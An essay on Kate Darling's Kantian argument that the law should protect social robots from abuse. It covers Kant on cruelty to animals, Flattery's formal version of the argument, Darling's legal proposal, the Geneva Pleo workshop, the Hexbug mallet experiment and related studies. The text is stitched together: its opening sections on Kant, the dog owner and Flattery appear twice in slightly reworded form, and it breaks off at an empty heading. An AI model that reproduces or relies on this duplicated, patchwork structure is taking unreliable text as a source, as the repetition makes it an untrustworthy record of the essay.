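# Kate Darling's Kantian case for legal protection of social robots

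## Kant's argument about animals and Darling's proposal for robots

In 2012 Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, asked whether the law should forbid abuse of lifelike robots, much as it forbids abuse of animals. She did not think the robots could suffer. One of her reasons for protecting them came from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards other people. She suggested that cruelty to robots has the same effect.

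She had in mind social robots, which are physical robots with some autonomous behaviour, designed to interact with people socially. Examples include Sony's AIBO dog, the toy dinosaur Pleo, and Paro, a robotic baby seal that nursing homes use for therapy. People tend to anthropomorphise such machines with little prompting, which means they attribute life, intentions or feelings to something that may have none. Darling (2012), in *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, an article for the magazine IEEE Spectrum, retells the story of a six-legged US military robot, built like a stick insect, that cleared landmines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time. The colonel in charge called off the test as inhumane, although nobody had designed the robot to be liked. She also mentions AIBO owners who put the robot out of the room before changing their clothes, although they knew it was a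 machine.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that a person can wrong it and not merely damage it. Many philosophers treat sentience as enough for moral status, so if Pleo were sentient, it would be easy to argue for protecting it. Darling assumed that Pleo is not sentient, so she needed an indirect duty, which is a duty that concerns one thing but that people owe to someone else. Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, gives the example of someone who owes money and can repay it only by cheque. That person has an indirect duty to write a cheque, but writing it is good only because it settles the debt. If the debtor also has cash, the cheque becomes optional.

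### The man who shoots his dog

Kant's best-known remarks on animals come from his Lectures on Ethics, which are notes that his students took. A dog has served its master long and faithfully and can no longer earn its keep, so the master has it shot. According to Kant the man breaches no duty to the dog, since the dog is "incapable of judgment". But he "damages the kindly and humane qualities in himself", and those are qualities he ought to exercise towards people. (The wording is Peter Heath's translation, as it appears in *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018), a blog post that defends the passage.)

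On Kant's view, the man owes the dog nothing, even after all those years, because the moral world is divided into persons and things. Korsgaard (2013) explains in *Kantian Ethics, Animals, and the Law* that a person is an end in herself, whom others may never use merely as a means, while a thing has at most a derived value, as a means to somebody's ends. Animals count as things because they lack reason. Kant adds a second step in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797). A duty binds one will through another, so whoever imposes it must be a person, and one we can meet in experience. On this view only a being that can have obligations can impose them, so a dog, which cannot have obligations, cannot impose any on the man.

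Baranzke (2004), in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, points out that Kant describes animals as having sensation and choice, and so disagrees with the followers of Descartes, who thought of them as mechanisms. In Kant's view, then, a dog can suffer, but its suffering gives it no claim on anyone. Someone who wants to protect robots can use his argument because it does not rely on the animal having moral status.

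For Kant, the act is wrong because of what it does to the man. In the lectures he reasons by analogy: the dog's long service is an "analogue of merit", and a master who rewards it is practising something he will need with people. The 2018 blog post is more explicit than Kant, arguing that people deal with dogs using the same skills and habits they have developed for dealing with human beings. In §17 of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, the only passage on the ethics of animals that Kant published himself, he emphasises feeling instead. A man's cruelty to animals "dulls his shared feeling of their suffering", and so wears away a natural disposition that helps people behave morally towards one another. Kant drew quite demanding rules from this, which Korsgaard lists: people should kill animals quickly and without pain, should not work them harder than they would work themselves, should avoid painful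 experiments merely for speculation, and should give an old working animal a comfortable retirement.

Scholars disagree about how much of Kant's argument depends on the psychological claim that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people, and the disagreement matters a good deal for robots. The claim was already old in Kant's day. William Hogarth had popularized it in 1751 with *The Four Stages of Cruelty*, a series of prints in which Tom Nero goes from tormenting animals to murder, and Kant cites the prints in his lectures. Baranzke considers this the weaker part of Kant's case, because it would give no reason to forbid maltreating animals if somebody showed that doing so has no effect on how people treat each other. She finds a stronger argument in Kant's placement of §17 among the perfect duties to oneself (strict duties that a person owes to the humanity in his own person) rather than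 among the duties to others. She concludes that a person who is cruel to animals violates a duty to himself, whether or not he goes on to mistreat other people.

Timmermann, by contrast, reads Kant as treating decent treatment of animals merely as a means of looking after one's own moral condition. On this reading, there would be no such duty if neglecting it did our moral capacities no harm. Timmermann quotes an awkward consequence from the philosopher Allen Wood: if torturing puppies happened to make people kinder to each other, Kant's argument would apparently make the torture a duty.

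Timmermann's reading seems to fit the wording of §17 better than Baranzke's, since Kant does give the dulling of sympathy as his reason. If Baranzke is right, the duty would not depend on any psychological claim, but it would also be a poor basis for legislation, because a duty to oneself is a strange thing for the police to enforce. Timmermann asks whether the state may interfere if duties involving animals are duties to the self, and leaves the question open. A lawmaker who wants a public reason for a ban more or less has to argue that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people. DRZE's *Brutalisation Argument*, an entry by a German reference centre for bioethics, names this claim as the basis of early animal protection laws.

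### The same argument for robots

The most careful version of the robot argument is by Tobias Flattery, a philosopher at Wake Forest University. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* (2023), first states Kant's argument about animals in two premises and a conclusion, and then puts robots in the animals' place. In slightly shortened form:

1. People who regularly treat sentient-like robots badly become more likely to treat humans badly. (Empirical)
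2. People ought to avoid doing things that make them more likely to treat humans badly. (Moral)
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

A sentient-like robot is one that looks and behaves like a sentient being. To treat it "badly" is to treat it in ways that would be wrong if it had moral status. Flattery assumes the second premise, as an obligation that other considerations can outweigh, and few people will disagree. The first premise is the spillover claim, that treating lifelike robots cruelly makes people treat other people worse. This is a causal claim about human psychology, which reading Kant cannot establish. It is also about what people do regularly, so it hardly covers a single kick in a bad mood.

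The conclusion so far is about how people should behave, not what the law should be. Flattery moves from conduct to law by arguing that society should prohibit, or at least strongly discourage, wrongs against humans, and by counting social norms with real force as "law" along with statutes. The move is harder to justify if "law" means only statutes, because many things that may coarsen people are legal.

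Flattery cites David Levy, and also Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, for versions of the obvious objection that dogs suffer and robots do not, so the analogy fails at the one point that matters. He answers that the animal's suffering was never Kant's direct reason against cruelty. Kant was concerned with the habit that the sight of suffering engages in the person who causes it, and a robot that yelps and cringes convincingly enough might engage the same habit. This seems to me right in substance as a defence of the argument's form, but the argument now depends on whether sympathy wears down in the same way when the person knows that the robot feels nothing.

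## Kant's argument about animals and Darling's proposal for robots

In 2012 Kate Darling, a researcher at the MIT Media Lab, asked whether the law should forbid people to abuse lifelike robots, much as it forbids them to abuse animals. She did not think the robots could suffer. One of her reasons for protecting them came from the eighteenth-century German philosopher Immanuel Kant, who held that a person who is cruel to animals becomes hard towards other people. She suggested that cruelty to robots has the same effect.

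Her proposal concerns social robots, which are physical robots with some autonomous behaviour that engineers design to interact with people socially. Examples include Paro, a robotic baby seal that nursing homes use for therapy, Sony's AIBO dog and the toy dinosaur Pleo. People tend to anthropomorphise such machines, attributing life, intentions or feelings to something that may have none, and it takes very little to trigger this. In *Extending Legal Protection to Social Robots*, an IEEE Spectrum article, Darling (2012) retells the story of a six-legged US military robot, modelled on a stick insect, that cleared landmines by stepping on them and lost a leg each time. Nobody had designed it to inspire affection, but the colonel in charge called off the test as inhumane. She also mentions AIBO owners who put the robot out of the room before changing their clothes, although they knew it was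 a robot.

Sentience is the capacity for experiences such as pleasure and pain. A being has moral status if it matters morally for its own sake, so that a person can wrong it and not merely damage it. Many philosophers treat sentience as enough for moral status, so the case for protecting Pleo would be simple if it were sentient. Darling assumed that Pleo is not sentient, so she needed an indirect duty, which is a duty that concerns one thing but that people owe to someone else. Timmermann (2005), in *When the Tail Wags the Dog*, gives the example of a debtor who can repay only by cheque and so has an indirect duty to write one. Writing the cheque is good only because it settles the debt, and it becomes optional if the debtor also has cash.

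### The man who shoots his dog

Kant's best-known remarks on animals come from his Lectures on Ethics, which are notes that his students took. A dog has served its master long and faithfully and can no longer earn its keep, so the master has it shot. According to Kant the man breaches no duty to the dog, since the dog is "incapable of judgment". But he "damages the kindly and humane qualities in himself", and those are qualities he ought to exercise towards people. (The wording is Peter Heath's translation, as it appears in *Kant on Our Duty to Animals* (2018), a blog post in defence of the passage.)

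Kant concludes in two steps that the man owes the dog nothing, even after all those years. He first divides the moral world into persons and things. As Korsgaard (2013) explains in *Kantian Ethics, Animals, and the Law*, a person is an end in herself, whom others may never use merely as a means, while a thing has at most a derived value, as a means to somebody's ends. Animals count as things because they lack reason. Kant then argues in the *Metaphysics of Morals* (1797) that a duty binds one will through another, so only a person whom we can meet in experience can impose one. On this view only a being that can have obligations can impose them, so a dog, which cannot have obligations, cannot impose them on the man.

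Baranzke (2004), in *Does Beast Suffering Count for Kant*, points out that Kant rejects the Cartesian view of animals as machines and describes them as having sensation and choice. In Kant's view, then, a dog can suffer, but its suffering gives it no claim on anyone. His argument is useful to someone who wants to protect robots because it doesn't rely on the animal having moral status.

For Kant, the act is wrong because of what it does to the man. In the lectures he argues by analogy that the dog's long service is an "analogue of merit", and that a master who rewards it is practising something he will need with people. According to the 2018 blog post, which explains the mechanism more fully than Kant does, someone who deals with a dog draws on the skills and habits he has developed for dealing with human beings. In §17 of the *Metaphysics of Morals*, the only passage on the ethics of animals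 that Kant published himself, he emphasises feeling instead. He writes that a person's cruelty to animals "dulls his shared feeling of their suffering", and so wears away a natural disposition that helps people to behave morally towards one another. Kant drew quite demanding rules from this, which Korsgaard lists. People should kill animals quickly and without pain, should not work them harder than they would work themselves, should avoid painful experiments that serve only speculation, and should give an old working animal a comfortable retirement.

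Scholars disagree about how much Kant's argument depends on the psychological claim that cruelty to animals leads to cruelty to people, and the disagreement matters a good deal for robots. The idea was already old in Kant's day. William Hogarth had popularized it in 1751 with *The Four Stages of Cruelty*, a series of prints in which Tom Nero goes from tormenting animals to murder, and Kant cites the prints in his lectures. Baranzke thinks the psychological claim is the weaker part of Kant's case, because if someone showed that maltreating animals has no effect on how people treat each other, it would give no reason to forbid it. She finds a stronger argument in the placement of §17. Kant puts it among the perfect duties to oneself (strict duties that a person owes to the humanity in his own person), not among the duties to others, and she concludes that the prohibition does not rest on any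 benefit to other people.

Timmermann, by contrast, reads Kant as valuing decent treatment of animals merely as a means of looking after one's own moral condition. On this reading, we would have no duty to treat animals decently if neglecting it did not harm our moral capacities. Timmermann quotes the philosopher Allen Wood on an awkward consequence of Kant's argument. If torturing puppies happened to make people kinder to each other, the argument would apparently make the torture a duty.

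Timmermann's reading seems to fit the wording of §17 better than Baranzke's, since Kant does give the dulling of sympathy as his reason. If Baranzke is right, the duty does not depend on any psychological assumption, but it is also a poor basis for legislation, because it would be strange for the police to enforce a duty to oneself. Timmermann asks whether the state may interfere if duties involving animals are duties to the self, and leaves the question open. A lawmaker who wants a public reason for a ban more or less has to rely on the claim that cruelty spreads to the treatment of people. According to *Brutalisation Argument*, an entry by DRZE, a German reference centre for bioethics, the same claim lay behind early animal protection laws.

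### The same argument for robots

Tobias Flattery, a philosopher at Wake Forest University, has given the robot argument its most careful form. Flattery, in *The Kant-Inspired Indirect Argument for Non-Sentient Robot Rights* (2023), first states Kant's argument about animals in two premises and a conclusion, and then puts robots in the animals' place. Slightly reworded, it runs:

1. People who regularly treat sentient-like robots badly become more likely to treat humans badly. (Empirical)
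2. People ought to avoid whatever makes them more likely to treat humans badly. (Moral)
3. So people ought to avoid treating sentient-like robots badly.

A sentient-like robot is one that looks and behaves like a sentient being. To treat it "badly" is to treat it in ways that would be wrong if it had moral status. The first premise, the spillover claim, is that treating lifelike robots cruelly makes people treat other people worse. This is a claim about cause and effect in human psychology, so Kant's writings can't establish it. It is also about what people do *regularly*, so it hardly applies to a single kick in a bad mood. Flattery simply assumes the second premise, as an obligation that other considerations can outweigh, and few people will dispute it.

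The conclusion so far concerns only how people should behave. To reach a conclusion about law, Flattery adds the premise that society should prohibit, or at least strongly discourage, wrongs against humans, and he counts social norms with real force as "law" along with statutes. If "law" means only statutes, the step is harder to justify, because many things that may coarsen people are legal.

An obvious objection is that dogs suffer and robots do not, so the analogy fails on the point that matters. Flattery cites David Levy, and also Deborah Johnson and Mario Verdicchio, for versions of this objection. He answers that Kant's direct concern was the habit of sympathy that the sight of suffering engages in the person who causes it, rather than the animal's suffering itself. A robot that yelps and cringes convincingly enough might engage the same habit. This answer preserves the form of the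 argument, but the argument now depends on whether sympathy wears down in the same way when the person knows that the machine feels nothing. Kant does not settle that question. Timmermann notices that Kant never mentions an artefact as something people could have a duty not to destroy. His examples of lifeless things are all products of nature, and one explanation Timmermann considers is that breaking artefacts does no psychological harm.

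Darling states the argument much more briefly than Flattery does, and combines two claims in one sentence. The sentence appears in her 2012 conference paper, which the blog post *Silicon Rights* (2012) quotes at length, and with a small change in her IEEE Spectrum article. She writes that our actions towards non-humans "reflect our morality", then adds, as if it were the same point, that by treating animals inhumanely "we become inhumane persons". She says this "logically extends" to robotic companions.

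But cruelty to a robot could show that someone already has a bad character without making it worse. A callous man might kick robots and people alike, and taking away the robot would do nothing for the people. The claim that cruelty to robots makes people worse depends on the spillover claim, and a law could prevent hardening only if such cruelty does harden people. This wouldn't follow logically from the fact, if it is one, that cruelty to dogs hardens people. That fact would be some evidence about cruelty to robots, and how much would depend on how alike dogs and robots seem to the person being cruel.

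Darling combined the two claims again in a 2013 talk at Harvard's Berkman Center. Zuckerman's notes on the talk, *Kate Darling on Robot Ethics*, have her quoting Kant as saying that we can judge a man's heart by his treatment of animals, "for" whoever is cruel to them becomes hard towards people as well. In Kant's lectures those are separate sentences, in the opposite order, and no "for" connects them in that way. Darling also mentioned that some American states check a household for child abuse after a report of animal abuse. This is a sensible use of cruelty as a warning sign, and it doesn't require believing that animal abuse causes child abuse. She also told of a woman who said she would have no problem torturing a robot and asked whether that made her a bad person, to which Darling's answer was yes.

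Tim Davies, an audience member from the Berkman Center, objected that this was virtue ethics, which is about people's character, whereas the law generally deals with consequences. That is a good objection to the answer Darling gave the woman, but it does not apply to the spillover claim, which is entirely about consequences.

### What Darling proposed

Darling was an intellectual property specialist when she took up the subject. She helped teach Lawrence Lessig's course "Robot Rights" in 2011, according to io9's *Should we extend legal rights to social robots?*, a press report on her paper. She presented the paper in April 2012 at We Robot, a conference at the University of Miami. In the abstract of its first version, *Extending Legal Rights to Social Robots* (2012), she raised the prospect of "limited legal rights" for robotic companions, modeled on animal abuse laws. By the time the paper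 came out as a chapter in *Robot Law* (2016), she had replaced "rights" with "protections" in the abstract and "Rights" with "Protection" in the title. "Protection" suits the argument better, since a right sounds like something that the robot itself holds.

Darling opens her September 2012 IEEE Spectrum article, which she based on the conference paper, with a non-Kantian reason for protecting robots: people want to protect the things they relate to. She argues that animal law already follows this wish more closely than it follows biology. Many Americans find it offensive to kill and eat horses, and this led to bans on horse slaughter, though no biological difference between horses and cows would justify them. Early campaigns to save the whales interested very few people, but support rose dramatically after the first recordings of whale song reached the public. Darling argues that sentiment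 may some day lead people to protect robots too, whether or not robots can feel anything.

These examples show that social sentiment influences legislators, though Darling concedes that one might object to basing laws on it instead of on consistent moral criteria. In the conference paper she distinguishes two views of what law is for. If law is a social contract that reflects what most people want, then enough demand for robot protection is a reason to grant it, and a legislature that ignores strong feelings risks discontent and vigilantism. On the second view, which the Kantian argument fits, law exists to steer behaviour for the general good, so someone must first weigh the benefits of protection against its drawbacks.

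Her next reason concerns children. Parents stop a toddler from kicking a robotic pet partly because it was expensive, but also because a small child could easily equate kicking it with kicking a cat or another child. Parents can handle this themselves at home. Darling argues that a general rule would also set a framework outside the home, and might spare a child from seeing older children on the playground "torturing" the same kind of robot she loves at home. This is perhaps the most persuasive part of the article, because it does not require anyone old enough to know the difference to confuse a robot with an animal.

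For adults, Darling needs a bolder claim, and here she draws on Kant. She suggests that even fully informed people may subconsciously blur the difference between alive and lifelike enough to justify treating robotic companions as we treat pets. She points to AIBO owners' dismay at a story about an AIBO thrown into a garbage can, and to videos of Pleo "torture" that began to circulate soon after the toy went on sale in 2007. The videos amused some viewers and led others to accuse the people who made them of horrible cruelty. (Darling later had people mistreat Pleos in a workshop of her own.) These reactions are evidence about onlookers and don't show whether the people in the videos went on to treat other people worse.

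The purpose of a law on Darling's model would be to limit what owners may do to their own robots, because most of the people in a position to abuse a household robot day after day are the ones who bought it. Property law already protects a robot against strangers, since anyone who smashes another person's AIBO has damaged that person's property, but it does not protect the robot against its owner. Darling's law would restrict owners in the same way as animal law, under which a farmer may not mistreat his own chickens, nor a pet owner his own dog.

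A law protecting social robots would need to define them. Darling's draft definition was an embodied object with a certain degree of autonomous behaviour, specifically designed for social interaction with humans. She acknowledged that this leaves out the stick-insect robot and other machines that people sympathise with even though they weren't designed for social interaction, and that it may still be too broad. Eduard Fosch-Villaronga reports in *Robots, Healthcare, and the Law* (2019) that her 2016 chapter added that the robot responds to mistreatment in a lifelike way. He doubts that this part applies generally, since a robot may respond in a lifelike way in other situations. It does fit the Kantian argument, though, because people are unlikely to feel much sympathy for a robot that lies still when someone hits it.

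Mistreatment is harder to define. Darling expected that lawmakers could settle many cases by analogy with animal abuse laws but that some difficult ones would remain, and in the conference paper she asked what would count as a robot's "death". A court can consider whether a dog suffered, but since robots don't suffer, it would have to judge their treatment by how it looks or how it affects the person responsible. Flattery's test is whether the act would be wrong if the robot had moral status. This would allow someone to take a whimpering robot apart for repair, just as a vet may hurt an animal to treat it, but it gives little guidance on whether wiping a robot's memory is abuse.

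Making and enforcing the law also costs money, and limits on what owners may do with their property could distort the market and discourage research and development. In the conference paper, Darling adds that protection might encourage society to stop distinguishing between real and fake, which would undermine values that people may want to keep. Companies might also exploit their customers' attachment to the machines, and a law could make this worse by raising the market value of social robots and speeding up their sale, though Darling allows that it might instead shrink production. She does not estimate any of these effects.

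Darling concludes cautiously that whether to protect social robots is "by no means simple" and that it is time to start thinking about what anthropomorphism means for society and how the legal system could address it. She called the analysis in the conference paper descriptive, a basis for a later discussion of what the law ought to be, and she does not urge legislatures to pass any law in the article.

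## What the Pleo workshop and the Hexbug experiment showed

Darling's Kantian reason for protecting robots is that cruelty to them could wear down people's sympathy, so it works only if people feel some sympathy for a robot they know is a machine. She noticed this sympathy in herself in 2008, when she bought a Pleo robot dinosaur and urged a friend to hold it up by the tail. It squirmed and whimpered, as she knew it would, but she soon asked him to put it down and began petting it to make it feel better. She tells the story in *Could You Kill a Robot Dinosaur?* (2021), an excerpt from her book *The New Breed*, and admits that her behaviour embarrassed her.

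### The workshop in Geneva

In February 2013 Darling put about 30 people, roughly 25 to 40 years old, in a similar position at a workshop at the Lift conference in Geneva. She ran it with Hannes Gassert, an old school acquaintance who helped to organise the conference and had asked her to give the workshop. Darling calls the participants unsuspecting, but some of them may have guessed what was coming. The workshop was called "Harming and Protecting Robots" and was advertised as exploring the psychology of "hurting and killing" robots, according to the description reproduced in IEET's *Harming and Protecting Robots* (2014).

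Darling and Gassert divided the participants into five groups and gave each group a Pleo. The groups played with the robots, named them and dressed them in pipe cleaners and construction paper for a fashion show, in which all five shared first place. After about 45 minutes the organisers announced a coffee break and told the groups to tie their Pleos to table legs first, so that the robots could not escape. Some people protested but complied.

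When the participants came back, the organisers told them that the robots had tried to escape and needed corporal punishment. The participants protested. A few tapped their robots softly on the back, but nobody would hit one hard, even after Darling and Gassert assured them that damage didn't matter. One participant swept her group's Pleo into her arms to protect it. Another took out her robot's batteries and explained, somewhat sheepishly, that she was trying to spare it pain.

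The organisers then uncovered a knife, a hammer and a hatchet. They had expected some people to say it was only a robot, and had planned to see how opinion shifted as they demanded more violence. Everyone refused to hurt the robots, so the organisers improvised. They offered to spare a group's Pleo if one of its members hit another group's with a hammer. One woman agreed, put the other Pleo on the floor and began to swing, but stopped halfway and bent down to pet it. She stood up to try again and found she couldn't. Finally Darling and Gassert threatened to destroy all the robots unless someone used the hatchet on one of them, and a man volunteered to sacrifice his own group's. He needed several blows to the neck before the dinosaur stopped moving. Gassert suggested a moment of silence, partly as a joke, and the room went quiet.

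Some retellings leave out the destruction of that one Pleo. Frick, in the Harvard Business Review article *When Your Boss Wears Metal Pants*, describes the group's "uniform refusal", which is right about the first orders but wrong about the end. Smithsonian Magazine's *Should Robots Have Rights?* includes the reluctant man and his hatchet. Accounts also differ on the number of robots. Darling counted four groups and called the destroyed robot Ralf in a statement printed in Improbable Research's *Abusing robots* in April 2013. Zuckerman recorded six robots at her talk in November, and the book gives five. The number matters little, but the fullest account of the workshop is by an organiser and was published eight years later.

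Darling says that the workshop "wasn't science". She mentions that people may have held back because the robots were expensive, which she thinks unlikely given what she saw, or because of social dynamics in the room. The second possibility is harder to dismiss, because each participant could see everyone else refusing, and whoever struck first would have had to do it in front of people who had just applauded the robots' costumes. People also giggled throughout, and Darling writes of a "collective willingness to suspend disbelief", so some of them may have been playing along. I would add that there was no comparison group. People who had spent an hour naming and dressing a teddy bear might also have been reluctant to take a hatchet to it, in which case the workshop is weak evidence about robots in particular.

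In the discussion afterwards, participants said they had felt uncomfortable mistreating the Pleos. But when the organisers asked whether the law should protect robots from abuse, most answered that this would be completely ridiculous. Darling compares them to people in the early days of the Western animal rights movement who agreed that cruelty was wrong but thought laws against it went too far. Opinion on robots may shift in the same way. For now, though, their answer fits poorly with her other argument of 2012, that people's feelings about robots might lead them to demand protection, since these participants had such feelings and most still didn't want the law.

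### The Hexbug experiment

Darling next wanted to know whether the reluctance came from empathy. In *Empathic concern and the effect of stories in human-robot interaction*, Darling, Nandy and Breazeal (2015) asked 101 people to use a mallet to hit a Hexbug Nano, a small toy that scuttles like an insect. They timed how long each person hesitated and compared this with the person's trait empathy, a general tendency to empathise, measured by questionnaire. If more empathic people hesitated longer, empathy was probably part of the reason.

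The experiment had a 3×2 design, with 16 to 18 people in each of the six conditions. Participants read one of two stories about the robot or no story, and the robot they watched either moved or stayed still. The researchers recruited participants through university mailing lists and did not tell them in advance that they would have to hit anything.

One story, which the researchers call the personified story, introduced the robot as Frank. Frank was friendly but easily distracted, had lived at the lab for a few months, liked the colour red and had recently played with some other bugs. The other, the experience story, gave the robot no name or personality. It said that "this object" had been around the lab for a few months, but that it got out of the building the week before and "has been behaving oddly ever since". After participants had watched the Hexbug and, in some cases, read a story,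 the experimenter brought out the mallet and told them to strike "Frank" or "the object".

The researchers measured hesitation on video, from the end of the instruction to the blow. If a participant misheard and asked what to do, the researchers restarted the clock after the answer, but they counted a question like "Will it hurt him?" as hesitation. They scored a refusal as one second longer than the longest measured hesitation. This choice affects the averages but not the statistical tests, which use only the order of the times, and they do not report how many people refused.

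Participants who read no story hesitated for 3.53 seconds on average, compared with 5.44 seconds for the personified story and 6.06 seconds for the experience story. Movement made no significant difference. Participants hesitated for an average of 4.84 seconds with moving robots and 5.13 seconds with motionless ones, a small difference in the opposite direction from the researchers' prediction.

The evidence for the story effect is weaker than these averages suggest. The p-values for the two stories were just under 0.045 and 0.047, and they came from one-tailed tests, which look for a difference only in the direction that the researchers predicted. That is defensible, since they did predict the direction, but two-tailed tests would have given about 0.09, which misses the usual threshold of 0.05. A breakdown by movement, which the researchers made after seeing the overall results, shows where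 the effect came from:

| Average hesitation | With a story | Without a story |
|---|---|---|
| Moving robot | 5.05 s | 4.44 s |
| Motionless robot | 6.45 s | 2.58 s |

The difference is large for motionless robots and remains significant after correcting for four comparisons. For moving robots, it could easily be due to chance. Darling and colleagues suggest that some participants disliked anything that moved like an insect, or that the stories led people to expect more than a Hexbug can do. Either may be true, but Darling's proposed law is about robots that behave autonomously, and the experiment showed a clear difference only for robots that were lying still.

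Nor is a name the whole explanation. The unnamed object with a history produced at least as much hesitation as Frank, and the two stories did not differ significantly. Darling's later summaries give the name more credit than this. In *The New Breed* she writes that people with high empathic concern hesitated more, "especially when we personified the Hexbug with a name". She told Lalji, in *Can We Learn About Empathy From Torturing Robots?*, an interview for Yes! Magazine, that calling the robot Frank and giving it a backstory had a "huge effect on the high-empathy people". The analysis behind these remarks combined both stories and covered only the motionless robots, so it cannot separate the effect of the name from the effect of having a story at all. (In the same interview she called movement the big driver of people's emotional responses to robots, which her own experiment had failed to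 find.)

The result for trait empathy is firmer. After the mallet task, participants completed three parts of the Interpersonal Reactivity Index, a standard questionnaire. The half who scored higher on empathic concern, which is compassion and concern for others, hesitated for 6.39 seconds on average, compared with 3.55 seconds for the lower half. This difference remains significant after correction for testing three scales. The other two parts measured fantasy, the tendency to identify with fictional characters, and personal distress, the discomfort a person feels at other people's bad experiences. Neither made a significant difference to hesitation.

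This helps with a problem in earlier studies, that people may hesitate because a robot looks valuable. Among the fifty or so people who saw a motionless robot, empathic concern went with hesitation only when there was a story (a correlation of 0.37, against −0.12 without one). If compassionate people were hesitating because they worried about the laboratory's property, the two should have gone together without a story as well. Some participants also explained themselves in terms of sympathy, and one felt for the robot because they had both been at the lab for only a few months. I find this fairly persuasive, although the sample is small and the statistical interaction only just significant. A correlation of 0.37 is also too weak to tell how empathic a particular person is, so Darling went too far when she told Lalji that the team could essentially tell from people's interactions with the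 robots whether their empathy was high or low.

The experiment measures whether empathic people hesitate to hit a robot, but the Kantian argument depends on whether hitting robots makes people less empathic. Testing that would require measuring people's empathy, or their conduct towards other people, after they have treated robots in different ways. Darling says in the book that the research leaves open "whether interacting with robots can change people's empathy".

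### How people react in other experiments

People are not always as gentle with robots as they were in Geneva. In *Exploring the abuse of robots*, Bartneck and Hu (2008) repeated Stanley Milgram's obedience experiment, in which an experimenter orders people to give a learner increasingly strong electric shocks, but used a robot as the learner. The robot shook its arms, complained of pain and begged them to stop. All 20 participants went up to the maximum of 450 volts. In the version of Milgram's experiment that Bartneck and Hu copied, which used a human actor as the learner, 40% did. The participants seemed to feel sorry for the robot but continued when the experimenter pressed them. The people in Geneva had an hour to grow fond of their robots and were in a room with others who also refused, and either could explain the difference. If Kant is right about habits, the Dutch participants are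 the more worrying case, because they overrode their apparent sympathy.

The direct forerunner of the Hexbug experiment came from the same university. In *To kill a mockingbird robot*, Bartneck, Verbunt and colleagues (2007) had 25 students play with a small crawling robot and then told them to kill it with a hammer, supposedly to stop it passing on its genes. Students hit robots that followed a flashlight well 3.36 times on average and robots that blundered about 9.64 times. The number of blows is hard to interpret, because one hard blow might be a mercy killing and some participants seemed to have trouble with the hammer. The researchers had also meant to time how long students hesitated, but the camera failed to record the sound.

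Other researchers have looked for a link between trait empathy and reactions to robots, with mixed results. In *Empathizing with robots* (2009), Laurel Riek and colleagues showed 120 people online films of humans mistreating four different robots. Viewers empathised more with the human-looking robots, but their general ability to empathise did not predict how much. In a 2013 study, Astrid Rosenthal-von der Pütten and colleagues showed 40 people clips of someone treating a Pleo kindly or torturing it. The torture clips agitated viewers, according to both physical measures and their own reports. Trait empathy did predict reactions in this study, but Darling and colleagues note that the relevant scale was fantasy, not empathic concern. The results may differ because these studies used films, while the Hexbug experiment used a real robot and a mallet, but the link is not yet settled.

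Sympathy for robots also seems to be weaker than sympathy for people. Bushwick's *Human Hearts Bleed for Abused Robots* describes a second experiment by Rosenthal-von der Pütten's group, in which 14 people watched similar clips in a brain scanner and the abuse of a human caused more concern than the abuse of the robot. In *Measuring empathy for human and robot hand pain using electroencephalography*, Suzuki, Galli and colleagues (2015) recorded the brain activity of 15 adults as they looked at pictures of human and robot hands in scenes such as a knife cutting a finger. The earlier part of the response seemed weaker for robot hands, though the difference was only marginally significant, and the later part was much the same for both.

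In the largest of these experiments, *Beyond the Uncanny Valley*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2025) recruited 201 people through Prolific, a website for finding research participants, and randomly assigned each to watch one of three clips of about 35 seconds. In one clip, a person broke the legs off a spider-like robot one by one. In another, people kicked and pushed a two-legged robot so that it kept falling over. In the third, people hit, shoved and taunted a humanoid robot made by Unitree. Viewers reported how angry and guilty they felt, and software tracked their facial expressions through their webcams.

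| Average response | Spider | Two-legged robot | Humanoid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reported anger | 3.04 | 4.19 | 4.12 |
| Reported guilt | 2.70 | 3.46 | 3.15 |
| Brief angry expressions | 0.01 | 0.42 | 0.06 |

Yang and colleagues conclude that people react more protectively to more humanlike robots. The anger scores support this, but they also report significantly more guilt for the humanoid than for the spider, which their pairwise comparison does not support. The clips also differed in more than the robot. Nobody taunted the spider, so some of the extra anger may have been anger at bullies. Film may also understate what people would feel in person, since Seo's thesis, *A simulated robot versus a real robot*, found more empathy for a physical robot than for a simulated one.

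*Whether We Care, How We Reason* (Yang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) seems to report the same experiment, since the number of participants, their average age and their overall anger score are identical. The researchers also scored each viewer's "progressivism", meaning how far concern for care and fairness outweighed concern for loyalty, authority and purity, and split the group at the median. Progressivism did not significantly change the effect of robot type, but written answers about the two more humanlike robots differed. Less progressive viewers tended to judge the abusers' character ("If you bully a machine, would you bully a child?"), while more progressive viewers tended to condemn the violence itself as well. Many viewers evidently believe some version of the spillover claim, but their belief is not evidence that it is true.

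Most viewers of the spider thought ordinary property law was enough, regardless of how progressive they were. Of the 68 less progressive viewers who saw one of the other two robots, roughly 40% supported some form of legal protection and 60% opposed it. The more progressive viewers of those robots often made protection conditional on something that has not happened yet, such as robots becoming sentient or joining households as family members.

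## Whether cruelty to robots makes people crueller to people

Supporters and critics of Darling's Kantian argument disagree mainly about the spillover claim. Flattery gives an account of how cruelty might spread. A robot that seems to be in distress triggers a moral reaction, such as sympathy or reluctance to go on. Anyone who regularly hits such robots has to suppress this reaction, and it gradually weakens. People rely on the same reaction in dealing with each other, because they rarely have time to deliberate about how to treat someone. A person in whom it has weakened will therefore treat people worse.

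There is decent evidence that robots trigger sympathy. In the Hexbug experiment, for example, people with more empathic concern hesitated longer before striking the robot. Bartneck and Hu's participants all gave a pleading robot the maximum shock, which suggests that people can also suppress their sympathy. But neither experiment tested whether sympathy weakens with repetition.

Cruelty to a robot might instead make people less cruel to each other. *Ascribing consciousness to artificial intelligence* contrasts "practice", in which people who abuse a machine go on to abuse other people more, with "relief", in which someone who has berated a chatbot is less likely to lash out at a person. The paper describes practice as more likely on the evidence so far. BBC Science Focus' *Robots are already with us* raises the possibility that abusing robots that writhe and scream could provide relief. If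 relief were the usual effect, Kant's argument would seem to imply that people should hit robots, much as Allen Wood said it might imply that they should torture puppies.

### Whether it matters that people know

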